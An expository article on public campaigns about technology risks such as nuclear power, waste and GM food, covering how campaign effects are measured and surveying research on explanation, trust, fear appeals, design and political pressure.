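# Public campaigns about technology risks, and whether they changed behaviour

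## What these campaigns are and how their effects are measured

A public campaign about a technology risk is an organised attempt to change what large numbers of people know, think or do about a technology that might harm them. Since 1945, governments, companies, scientists and activist groups have run such campaigns about nuclear weapons and nuclear waste, the gases in spray cans, online surveillance, artificial intelligence and genetically modified food. Organisers can usually say how many people their message might have reached, but it is much harder to establish whether those people then behaved differently and whether the campaign was the reason.

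Communication researchers use a stricter definition. *Public Communication Campaigns* (Rice and Atkin, 2009) defines a campaign as a deliberate attempt to inform, persuade or motivate a large and fairly well-defined audience. It generally serves a non-commercial benefit, runs for a set period and uses organised communication that includes the mass media, often with some person-to-person support. The non-commercial criterion fits technology campaigns badly, because a power company that advertises the safety of a waste site has money at stake, even if it sincerely believes that the public would gain. Industry campaigns still belong to the subject, since they use the same methods to influence the same opinions.

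### Kinds of campaign

Campaigns differ in how much they explain. A *simple message* is a short claim, image or instruction that people can take in at a glance and that leaves out how the technology works, such as a poster telling drivers to fasten their seat belts. An *explanation* covers how a technology works, how it could cause harm and how likely that harm is, as in a booklet about the risks of different ways of making electricity.

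Campaigns also differ in direction. A *warning campaign* tries to raise concern, as when environmentalists told shoppers that spray-can gases were damaging the ozone layer. A *reassuring campaign* tries to lower it, as when a nuclear company tells a town that buried waste will stay where it is. Either kind can be a short slogan or a long technical lecture. Researchers who compare a frightening poster with a calm booklet are varying both length and direction, so they cannot tell which made the difference.

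*Public Communication Campaign Evaluation* (Coffman, 2002), a review for the Harvard Family Research Project, distinguishes campaigns to change individual habits from "public will" campaigns, which try to build pressure for a change of policy. Tobacco campaigners began by trying to change smokers' habits. When that stopped producing results, they publicised the dangers of second-hand smoke to everyone else, which helped to win smoking bans in most public places. A campaign for a ban can succeed even if nobody in its audience changes a habit beforehand.

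### From message to result

A campaign message has to go through several steps to produce a result. It has to reach a person (exposure), who has to notice it (awareness) and understand it. It may then change the person's *attitude*, meaning how far they are for or against something, which researchers usually measure through surveys. The next steps are the intention to act and *behaviour*, which here means what observers see people do, as distinct from what people say they do. Finally, if enough people act or complain, legislators may change the law or companies may change their products. Rice and Atkin set out the psychologist William McGuire's version of this sequence, which has 13 steps, including liking the message, remembering it and encouraging others to do the same.

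An invented example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Suppose an advertisement runs in a town of 1,000 people.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the town | | 1,000 |
| Notice the advertisement | 60% | 600 |
| Understand it | 50% | 300 |
| Change their view | 40% | 120 |
| Act | 30% | 36 |

None of these rates is bad for an advertisement, but fewer than 4 people in 100 act. The sponsor could truthfully announce that most of the town noticed the advertisement, or that 300 people understood it. Because the rates multiply, extra publicity would have a limited effect. If every resident noticed the advertisement, the number who act would rise from 36 to 60. The figure of 36 also measures the advertisement's effect only if all 36 people acted because of it. If 20 of them would have acted anyway, the advertisement changed the behaviour of 16.

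Real campaigns also lose people at the first steps. Rice and Atkin cite a pooled analysis of 48 American health campaigns in which, on average, only 40% of people in the communities concerned recalled any exposure. They also mention a cancer research foundation that ran more than 15 million online advertisements in two months and gained nine new donors. Sponsors often report "media impressions", which Coffman explains count everyone who *might* have seen an advertisement, so they don't account for even the first row of losses in the table.

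Success at one step, such as improving understanding, is weak evidence of success at the next, such as changing attitudes, because each depends on different things. According to the deficit model, the public resists a technology because it lacks knowledge, so supplying knowledge should reduce resistance. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) reviewed surveys of the public understanding of science (PUS) in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* People who know more science tend to be slightly more favourable to it, but their attitudes also vary more, and on controversial subjects the link between knowledge and attitude weakens or disappears. Knowledge also makes attitudes harder to change, whether they are favourable or unfavourable.

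In *Risk* (1989), a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, Baruch Fischhoff adds that people may understand a message but reject it because they doubt the sender's competence or motives. Low scores for understanding can also mislead. In a 1986 report, the Institute of Medicine lamented that only 41% of Americans knew that a virus causes AIDS. Fischhoff replied that it would be hard to name a practical decision that depended on knowing this. He considers comprehension a convenient substitute for measuring what ought to matter, whether people end up better off.

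Coffman quotes a standard list of campaign outcomes (awareness, knowledge, attitudes, intentions, reported behaviour, behaviour) and warns that more outside influences affect each successive stage. A person may fully intend to act but lack the money, the skill or a product to switch to. The stages can also occur in a different order. For example, someone who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine may later come to approve of seat belts. A new law is weak evidence that the public changed its mind, since lobbying or a cheap substitute may have led to it.

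The same 48 health campaigns produced 7 to 10% more behaviour change in communities that had a campaign than in those that did not, a correlation of .09 where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Campaigns were better at starting a new habit (12%) than at stopping an old one (5%) or preventing one (4%). The effect was 17% where enforcement accompanied the message and 14% where the message contained new information. These figures may overstate what technology campaigns achieve. Rice and Atkin observe that most campaigns have succeeded only when they promoted a benefit to the individual, whereas much of what technology campaigners ask for, such as a ban on a gas or a weapon, benefits everybody at once.

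### Ways of judging a campaign

Campaigners do a lot of research before a launch, using polls and focus groups, but much less afterwards. Coffman found that some cite the number of brochures sent or articles placed as proof of success, though these counts only measure how active the campaign was. Measuring a campaign's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Methods of judging campaigns differ in how they make that estimate, and some don't make one at all.

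In a **randomised experiment**, researchers choose at random who receives the message. The people who don't receive it form the *control group*. In one seat-belt experiment, households on one of a town's two television cables got the advertisements and households on the other did not. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, so a later difference between them measures its effect. This is the most trustworthy method, but it is rarely possible for a national campaign because almost nobody is left unexposed to serve as a control. Researchers therefore often test messages on volunteers in a laboratory or an online survey. Participants have to look at the message, which removes the first loss in the table above, and researchers commonly record an opinion a few minutes later instead of an action months later. A good result shows that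 a message *can* persuade people who pay attention to it.

A **before-and-after survey without a control group** is cheaper but provides much weaker evidence. Rice and Atkin list the standard threats, any of which can create a false effect or hide a real one. Other events during the campaign may change opinion (history). For example, a campaign to reassure Europeans about reactors that was running when the Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986 would have appeared to fail badly, whatever its leaflets contained. Opinion may also have been changing already (maturation). The first interview can make people think about a subject they had ignored (testing), and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse (selection).

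Adding a **comparison group** to the survey deals with part of the problem. Researchers take the change in the place that had the campaign and subtract the change in a similar place that did not:

effect = (after − before, with campaign) − (after − before, without campaign)

In an invented example, concern rises from 30% to 42% in the campaign town and from 30% to 38% in its neighbour. Someone who surveyed only the first town would attribute a rise of 12 percentage points to the campaign, but subtracting the neighbour's rise leaves 4. The subtraction works only if concern would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the campaign. A local accident or a factory closure in one of them breaks that assumption. If the message reaches the second town through newspapers or friends, the calculation will understate the effect.

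Sales figures and roadside counts, such as counts of passing drivers wearing seat belts, record behaviour directly and don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But they don't show why behaviour changed. Sales of a product may fall because shoppers became afraid of it, because the price went up, or because the manufacturer withdrew it, so these measures need a comparison group as much as surveys do. Roadside counts can also miss some drivers. Observers at one junction on weekday mornings will see commuters but not Saturday-night drivers.

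The last method is to **ask people whether the message changed them**. Pollsters often do this, but the answers are nearly worthless as a measure of change. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) begins with a poll from Alabama's 2017 Senate race, taken after women accused the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, of sexual misconduct when they were underage. When asked how the allegations had affected them, 29% of voters said they were more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock argue that people use such questions to report their current position, so Moore's voters meant that they supported him anyway.

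Graham and Coppock tested this with information that most people had not heard, including a harassment accusation against a little-known Minnesota Republican, Tony Cornish. When asked directly, nearly nine in ten Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans reported no effect. Graham and Coppock then compared people who had read about the accusation with a random group who had not. Democrats had barely moved, presumably because they had little support to withdraw, while Republican support had dropped by about two points on a seven-point scale. Asking people for their current view, and then for the view they would have held without the information, gave more accurate answers, but Republicans still guessed only about half of their actual drop. The mechanism is not specific to politicians, so people who already fear nuclear waste will probably say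 that a leaflet about it made them more afraid, whether or not it did.

People also misreport what they do, which is why "reported behaviour" and "behaviour" are separate items on Coffman's list.

If a sound evaluation finds no effect, the message may have been wrong, or hardly anyone may have received it. Rice and Atkin call the first a failure of theory and the second a failure of the programme, and only the first is a reason to abandon the idea behind the campaign. Coffman describes some evaluators who would rather gather quick, practical feedback to improve a campaign while it is running than try to prove what it caused. It is reasonable for organisers to want that feedback, but it can't establish whether the campaign changed anyone's behaviour.

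### Why the public and experts rank risks differently

Many campaigns start from experts' belief that the public fears the wrong things. *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky. So the public is not simply more nervous about radiation in general.

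The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to judge some 90 activities and technologies on qualities other than the number of deaths. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article on that work, reports that people saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable. They thought microwave ovens were poorly understood and slow to show any harm, but also voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rated nuclear power badly on almost every quality. They dreaded it and considered it involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown, unfairly distributed, probably fatal and potentially catastrophic. Cars raised few of these worries, although they kill far more people every year.

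Fischhoff interprets lay people's ratings of "risk" as a blend of estimated deaths in an average year and judgements about catastrophe and fairness. On this reading, experts who mean only the expected number of deaths are using the same word for a different quantity. A person can accept the official death figures and still object to a reactor because an accident could empty a city, or because the neighbours bear the danger while others get the electricity. Better statistics do not resolve that objection and may even strengthen it. Fischhoff holds that if honest information leads to more opposition, neither the sender nor the audience is at fault. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic warned that officials' well-intended policies may be ineffective unless they understand how people think about risk.

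## Five views of what changes minds and habits

Anyone who plans a campaign has to guess what keeps a message from changing what people think or do. A planner who thinks people misunderstand a technology will write a booklet about it. One who thinks they distrust its owner will look for a different spokesperson, and one who thinks they are too busy to act may give up on messages and try to get the product changed. Since 1945, researchers, officials and campaigners have defended five main views on this, called here explanation, trust, warning, design and pressure. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because some of these people were trying to explain attitudes and others habits or laws.

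### Explanation: people who understand a technology judge it better

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, made the classic case for explaining science to the public in its 1985 report *The Public Understanding of Science*. It is usually called the Bodmer report, after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *"The Public Understanding of Science" – a generation on* that British scientists felt under attack at the time, and that the Society thought it had to deal with public ignorance and indifference.

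Bodmer's group argued that almost every public issue has a scientific side, and gave radioactive waste, whooping-cough vaccine and seat-belt rules as examples. Citizens who hear rival interest groups argue about nuclear power need to know some of the facts and be able to tell good evidence from bad. The group put particular weight on numbers. A 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from the whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, yet parents who knew they carried a genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having a child with an abnormality. The group also cited the epidemiologist Richard Peto's estimate that, of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, one will be murdered, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking. On this view, understanding lets people compare risks like these, put their fears in proportion and make better choices.

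The report is more careful than its reputation suggests. It says that informed decisions are likely to be better than uninformed ones, but denies that understanding would automatically produce agreement or lead a country to the "right" decisions. It also asks for research into whether people who know more science use it when they form views on policy, effectively admitting that nobody knew. But it also complains that hostility to science was weakening British industry. Anyone who shares that complaint will be tempted to count an explanation as a success only if the public becomes friendlier to science.

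This way of thinking, which critics called the deficit model, is older than the Bodmer report. Bauer and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when researchers began to test adults with quiz questions, such as whether the Sun goes round the Earth, and treated low scores as a reason for more science teaching. In 1983 the American researcher Jon Miller made appreciation of the benefits of science part of his definition of scientific literacy, so a well-informed critic could not count as literate. After 1985 the worry shifted from what people knew about science to whether they approved of it. Some wanted to train the public to reason about probability, while others wanted to market science like a car or washing powder. By 2000 one British classification had divided the public into six groups, including "technophiles" and the "not for me".

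The deficit model has been criticised for nearly as long as it has existed. Otway, Maurer and Thomas argued in *Nuclear power* (1978) that technologists were wrong to expect information to change opinion by rational persuasion, since technical and environmental questions played a fairly small part in attitudes to nuclear power. By the mid-1990s many researchers were looking for the deficit among experts instead of the public. Jane Gregory reviewed British policy and concluded that scientists had much to learn about the media and the public. A House of Lords committee criticised the deficit model in 2000 and recommended dialogue. When the Royal Society returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026, it described a field that had moved a long way towards two-way engagement.

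Some researchers thought the reaction against the deficit model had gone too far. The model's critics had mostly relied on case studies and its defenders on surveys, so the two camps seldom tested each other's claims. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested both with survey data. They measured what people knew about science and about its social and political setting, then looked at how the two combined. They concluded that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but that its effect is more complicated than the deficit model allows. *Attitudes to biotechnology*, a related analysis, estimated what public opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people. Knowledge again appeared to matter, but its effect depended on what the technology was used for and on the person's place in society.

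David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gave a similar warning at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015). He thought it dangerous to "overcorrect" and treat facts as irrelevant, although nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. This version of the explanation view is hard to dismiss, but it is much less useful to a company seeking approval, because it doesn't imply that people who understand a product will like it.

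### Trust: people judge the speaker before the facts

Paul Slovic, Brian Wynne and Dan Kahan all argue that more facts from a distrusted source will achieve little. They disagree about where the distrust comes from, and so about what to do about it.

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, blamed conflicts over risk on distrust of the people who manage it, and rejected the idea that the public was ignorant or irrational. He had been studying the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where, as Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, reported, people who distrusted the Department of Energy were much more likely to oppose the site. His *asymmetry principle* is that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He gave four reasons:

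- Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often that nothing happened.
- When people notice both, the bad event has more influence on them.
- People find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news.
- Distrust feeds itself, because people avoid an organisation they distrust and put the worst construction on whatever it does next.

A power station can run safely for years unnoticed, then lose its reputation in an afternoon. Slovic asked students to rate how strongly each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. They said bad news would affect it much more than good news. Almost the only good news that mattered was that a board of local people and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

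That evidence is weaker than the principle's fame suggests. The students were predicting how news would change their minds, and Graham and Coppock found that people judge this poorly even after the event. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about GM food. They suggested that bad news may have counted for more because many Britons already disliked GM food and the news agreed with what they believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys in which people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered as well as the kind of news. A trusted organisation may therefore survive much bad news, but both explanations predict that bad news will outweigh good news for a distrusted one.

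Wynne, a sociologist, thinks much distrust is earned. His *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. Scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the sale and movement of sheep, said the ban would last three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which trap caesium, but the hills had acid peat, where the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating it.

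The farmers didn't know the chemistry either, but they knew their sheep. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots for an experiment, farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition and spoil the results. The scientists ignored the warning, then later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. One official expected radiation levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw. A farmer replied that he had never heard of a sheep that would look at straw. The farmers also lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex and remembered the secrecy over a reactor fire there in 1957.

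From such remarks Wynne drew up a list of tests that lay people reasonably apply to experts. They ask whether the experts' predictions come true, whether they take account of what others know, whether they admit mistakes, who employs them, and how that employer has behaved before. People can apply these tests without knowing what caesium is. Wynne accused the Royal Society of assuming that the public was unable or unwilling to understand correct messages. He thought that this assumption alienated people, whose reaction then seemed to confirm it.

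Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, made the same case about GM crops after running 55 discussion groups in five countries. Participants knew little genetics, but their main questions were about who would benefit, who had decided, and who would answer for any harm. They relied mostly on what they knew of institutions' past behaviour. On this view, institutions would have to admit errors and uncertainty, and punish mismanagement, consistently and over many years, rather than just improve their public relations.

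Wynne's farmers were unusually able to check the experts' claims, because many of those claims were about sheep, which the farmers knew well. Most people have no comparable knowledge for checking an engineer's claims about a reactor, so they have to rely on someone else. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has a theory about whom they choose.

In *Fixing the communications failure* (2010), Kahan attributes disagreement about nuclear waste and climate change to *cultural cognition*, the influence of group values on what people believe about risk. Opinions on these subjects follow moral outlook. If people disagreed because the science is difficult, their opinions would be random or follow their education. People who admire individual enterprise and respect authority tend to dismiss environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce and industry. People who put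 equality and community first find the same dangers easy to believe in, because they already suspect industry of causing injustice. Members of either group could lose their friends' good opinion by changing sides. Both groups therefore judge evidence in their own side's favour, as football supporters judge a referee's disputed decision.

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition predicts that people with opposed values will move further apart as they learn more science, because people who reason well are also better at defending their group's position. Kahan (2015), in *What is the "science of science communication"?*, contrasts this theory with the "public irrationality thesis", which says that people misjudge risks because they know little science and rely on gut feeling. If that thesis were right, people with opposed values should come closer together as they learn more.

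Kahan proposes two remedies. One is to present a danger along with responses that the audience admires. Someone who hates regulation may take climate change more seriously after hearing that nuclear power is among the possible answers. The other is to have experts with visibly different outlooks vouch for the facts, which reduced polarisation in an experiment on a vaccine. He also limits his theory, noting that most risks, including those of medical X-rays and artificial sweeteners, do not divide people by values. People divide this way when an opinion about a technology becomes a sign of loyalty to a group, and campaigners who ridicule their opponents help to cause this.

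### Warning: a vivid danger moves people when an explanation does not

In the autumn of 1945 scientists who had built the atomic bomb began to organise to bring atomic energy under international control, and they thought they had little time. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of the American magazine *Collier's* that he was writing to frighten them. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, imagined the same destruction in New York for *One World or None* (1946), a best-selling collection of essays. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped to found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, later said the purpose was to scare people into rationality. In 1947 the Bulletin put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, an image readers could understand at once without learning anything about how a bomb works.

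The case for frightening warnings starts from people's limited attention. Most people will never study nuclear physics, and a casualty estimate in the millions is too large to mean much to them, but a picture of their own street on fire means something. Fear also makes the danger feel urgent, which a calm booklet does not. Research cited by Slovic and colleagues gives part of this argument some support. It links people's mental images of nuclear war to how active they are in antinuclear politics, though the link could also arise because activists spend more time picturing the war they hope to prevent.

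Later campaigners used the same method. In the early 1980s Helen Caldicott and other members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group, toured the country describing what a single nuclear bomb would do to the city where they were speaking. Rachel Carson opened *Silent Spring* (1962), her book on pesticides, with a fable about a town where the birds had stopped singing, before explaining the chemistry. Holders of this view accept that a warning can lead into an explanation, as it does in Carson's book, but they dispute that the explanation would have been enough on its own.

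Many psychologists who study fear appeals say that frightened people will act, provided they believe that there is something they can do and that it will work. Otherwise, they may deal with the fear by avoiding the subject. A warning about spray cans meets this condition easily, because a shopper can buy a different product. The atomic scientists were asking for international control of atomic energy, which no reader of *Collier's* could bring about alone.

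Kahan objects that people's attention to vivid dangers might explain why the public as a whole fears the wrong things, but cannot explain why people with different values react differently to the same evidence.

### Design: rules, products and defaults change habits

William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the US government's road safety agency in 1966, thought his predecessors had focused too much on drivers' mistakes. Crashes injure people because energy reaches the body faster than the body can bear. In a 1970 article, *On the Escape of Tigers*, he compared such energy to a dangerous animal and listed ten ways of limiting the damage. These included putting up a barrier and softening the surface that a person hits, but not urging the potential victim to be careful.

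Haddon and his colleague Leon Robertson, a sociologist, distinguished measures that need people's cooperation from those that work automatically. A seat belt campaign has to persuade a driver who makes 1,000 trips a year to buckle up 1,000 times, every year, and has to start afresh with each new driver, whereas an engineer has to build a softer dashboard only once. The people in most danger, such as drunk drivers, are also among the least likely to follow advice. Laws that require a habit fall between the two kinds of measure, since people can disobey them but have a reason not to.

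The lawyers Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider extended this scepticism to information that companies have to give their customers. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) they argued that such disclosures fail and that better writing cannot fix them. Most people cannot absorb everything in a single privacy policy or loan agreement, and even if each were short, they would encounter too many in a year to read them all. Simpler wording does not reduce the number of documents or make the underlying choice easier. Ben-Shahar later tested simplified privacy notices in an experiment.

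In computer security, Angela Sasse made a related argument in defence of the users experts blame. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), written with Anne Adams, showed that employees broke password rules largely because the rules got in the way of their work. Sasse and other colleagues later proposed that people have a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will put into security for their employer's benefit. Once they reach that limit, another poster about passwords only adds to the demands on them. The sensible response is to make the safe choice the easy one, for instance by changing the default setting, which applies when a person does nothing.

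These authors don't need to claim that people are stupid or indifferent. Someone may care about privacy, understand the danger and still click "accept", because reading the terms would take half an hour and change nothing. The view explains less about where good rules and products come from. A manufacturer may not want to pay for better products, and drivers who resent a safety device can disconnect it or complain to their legislators.

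### Pressure: campaigns work through companies and governments

The historian Lawrence Wittner has made the fullest argument for this view in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history of the nuclear disarmament movement published between 1993 and 2003. He starts by noting that governments have repeatedly accepted limits on nuclear weapons that they had not wanted, and have not used the weapons in war since 1945. Wittner thinks the usual explanation, that each side feared retaliation, leaves out public protest, and he looked for its influence in government archives and interviews with former officials. Leaders who dismissed protesters in public often worried in private about losing votes or allies.

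In this account, a campaign needs enough visible support to make a policy politically damaging for those in charge, and it can succeed without changing most people's habits or even their minds. Campaigners have planned on that basis. When Randall Forsberg drafted the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in 1980, she asked only that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. People could vote for that in a local referendum without mastering the details of missile systems. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 United Nations treaty banning the weapons, argues that a ban puts pressure even on countries that refuse to sign, because it stigmatizes the weapons and gives banks a reason to stop financing their makers.

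Customers can put similar pressure on companies. Marris and colleagues found that some people wanted labels on GM food partly so that they could boycott it and "send a message" to manufacturers about matters other than their own health. A few thousand such shoppers might worry a supermarket even if its other customers had noticed nothing.

Whether a campaign led to a treaty is hard to prove, because campaigners have reason to claim credit and governments have reason to deny it to them. Archives are better evidence than either side's speeches, but a minister who wrote a worried note about protesters may still have changed the policy for some other reason.

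### Where the views part

Several of these views are compatible. The design and pressure views fit together because somebody has to win the rule that makes cars safer, and a campaign may be how they do it. The warning view fits with the pressure view if frightened people join organisations or write to their representatives. Sturgis and Allum's version of the explanation view fits with the trust view because, in both, the effect of a fact can depend on who hears it and what else they know. Wynne agrees with Bodmer that knowledge matters, though he means knowledge of institutions.

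The stronger versions conflict. Someone who expects knowledge to bring the public round to the experts cannot also accept Kahan's theory, at least for technologies that have become badges of loyalty. Someone who expects frightened people to change their own routines is disagreeing with Haddon. The views conflict on five questions:

- Does understanding change judgement, so that people who learn more move towards the experts' estimates, as the explanation view predicts, or do those with opposed values stay apart or move further apart, as Kahan's version of the trust view predicts?
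- Does the speaker outweigh the content, so that the same facts persuade people when they come from a trusted source and fail when they come from a distrusted one, as the trust view predicts, or will a clear explanation or a vivid warning work whoever delivers it, as the strong forms of the explanation and warning views predict?
- Does fear produce action, as the warning view predicts, or will frightened people mostly carry on as before unless someone gives them an easy step to take, as the design view predicts, or an organisation to join, as the pressure view predicts?
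- Does concern become behaviour, so that people who grow more worried also change their habits, as the explanation and warning views predict, or will habits stay the same until a rule, a product or a default changes, as the design view predicts?
- Does the effect run through individuals, so that large numbers of people change their minds or habits before companies and governments do, as the explanation and warning views predict, or will institutions give way to a committed minority while most people's habits are still the same, as the pressure view predicts?

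## Does understanding a technology make people accept it?

Campaigners often confuse whether people who know more about a technology are more in favour of it with whether teaching people about it makes them more favourable. A survey can answer the first question, but the second takes an experiment. People who already like a technology may choose to read about it, and a scientific family may give a child both the knowledge and the liking. In either case, well-informed people would be more favourable, but a leaflet might still not change anyone's view.

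### Whether well-informed people are more favourable

The largest study of the first question is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) analysed the raw data from 193 national surveys, carried out in 40 countries over about 15 years. They didn't rely on published results because journals are more likely to publish striking findings. The surveys measured knowledge with a short true-or-false quiz, with items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. The analysis adjusted for age, sex and education.

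The average link between knowledge and favourable attitudes was 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. If two people had the same age, sex and education, but one had an average quiz score and the other scored one standard deviation higher (better than about five-sixths of the population), the better-informed person would be more favourable by only 0.08 of a standard deviation.

The figures for particular subjects, calculated by adding up the study's published estimates, are just as modest. The last column shows how often a guess about people's acceptance would be right if it were based on their understanding, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If there were no link, the guess would be right 50% of the time.

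| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Link | Pairs in 100 where the better-informed person is more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 | 54 |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 | 54 |
| General science | GM food | 0.03 | 51 |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 | 52 |

Scores on a general science quiz barely predict who accepts GM food, and scores on a genetics quiz predict it only slightly better. Allum and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that knowledge closely related to the subject matters most. They could not check this for nuclear power because the surveys did not separately test what people knew about reactors.

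The link is small but robust. It barely varied with the year of the survey, and differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in results. When the researchers added 200 hypothetical findings of zero, to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell to 0.05 but was still distinguishable from zero. They deliberately made no claim about what causes the link.

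*Science Literacy or Value Predisposition?* (Ho, Leong and colleagues, 2019) pooled 34 studies on nuclear energy, with 32,938 participants. In the six studies that measured both knowledge and acceptance, people who knew more were less accepting of nuclear energy, with a correlation of −0.16. Acceptance correlated positively with trust in the authorities (0.13) and more strongly with a belief that nuclear energy is beneficial (0.48). Ho and colleagues concluded that people rely much more on values and mental shortcuts than on scientific knowledge.

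The data don't fully support that conclusion. Trust predicted acceptance no better than knowledge did, and the argument that people rely on shortcuts rests mainly on their beliefs about benefits and costs. But thinking that reactors do a lot of good is already close to accepting them, so the correlation of 0.48 between the two explains rather little. Trust may affect acceptance indirectly by making people more likely to see benefits, since it had a correlation of 0.52 with seeing them.

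The negative estimate for knowledge is also uncertain. Some of the six studies tested knowledge of general science and others tested facts about nuclear energy, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this mixture produced the odd result. Their plausible range for the estimate is −0.30 to −0.02. Allum's estimate is better evidence because it uses similar quizzes and the same adjustments throughout. Neither estimate gives a company much reason to expect an informed public to support it.

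### People who feel informed

People act on what they think they know, which a quiz doesn't measure. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food, how well they thought they understood it, and whether 15 statements about science were true. The strongest opponents had the lowest quiz scores but rated their own understanding highest. Self-rated understanding rose by about one and a half points out of seven between no opposition and extreme opposition, the two ends of a seven-point scale.

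When the researchers asked another sample for their main reason for opposing the technology, nearly three-quarters named food safety or health, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to do so. The researchers asked because opponents might instead care about pesticides or corporate power, which would make a quiz about electrons irrelevant to their objections.

In Germany and France, opponents again felt better informed, but the drop in quiz scores was too small to be sure of in those samples. An older European survey showed the drop in 20 of 25 countries. For climate change, the researchers found no clear pattern.

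Strong supporters of science, like strong opponents, tend to feel sure they understand it. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, used a survey of about 2,000 British adults whose answers could range from strongly hostile to strongly supportive. Fernbach's earlier scale stopped at "no opposition", so it grouped enthusiasts with people who didn't care. In the British data, confidence was high at both ends and lower in the middle, but only the enthusiasts scored well enough on the quiz to justify their confidence.

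This may help explain why other studies disagree about confidence. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that people who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk in GM food and were less inclined to buy it. They also tended to have more education, more income and more exposure to negative information, so they don't fit the deficit model's picture of an uneducated public. But *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who felt better informed were more likely to think GM food safe. If confident people are concentrated at both extremes of opinion, the average in a particular sample will depend on which extreme has more of them.

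For a campaigner, the awkward part is that the people an explanation is aimed at may think they have already had it.

### Knowledge and group loyalty

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) is the main study behind Kahan's prediction that learning makes people with opposed values disagree more. In January 2010, 1,540 American adults answered eight science questions and 14 arithmetic problems, then rated the risks of climate change and nuclear power from 0 to 10. They also answered questions that the researchers used to sort them by values.

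Most accounts of the study focus on climate change. As scores rose, people who favour equality and community became slightly more worried about it, while people who favour enterprise and authority became less worried. The gap between the groups grew from about 4.7 points among low scorers to 5.6 among high scorers. The nuclear results look different. The table gives ratings of nuclear risk predicted from the study's regression figures. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average score.

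| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Favour equality and community | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Favour enterprise and authority | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The gap widens at the higher score, as Kahan predicted, but both groups are also less worried, as the deficit model predicts. A nuclear company could reasonably see the lower worry as good news, while a student of polarisation could reasonably see the wider gap as bad news.

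The widening is also slight. Allowing for it raised the share of differences in nuclear concern explained by the statistical model from 15% to 16%. The study compared people who already had high and low scores, without teaching them anything, and most of the score came from arithmetic. It is therefore evidence about numerate people rather than about people who have read a booklet on reactors.

The survey pattern itself has held up for some subjects. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found it for climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research in a large American survey, but found little sign of it for GM food. That fits Fernbach's data, in which American liberals and conservatives opposed GM food about equally. Kahan would expect this of a subject on which people's views have not become a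 sign of group loyalty.

His explanation for the pattern, that people who reason well use the skill to defend their side, has held up less well. He later tested it in an experiment where participants read a small table of results from a made-up study, on gun control for instance, and had to work out what it showed. The numbers were arranged so that a quick glance gave the wrong answer. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but lost that advantage when it didn't.

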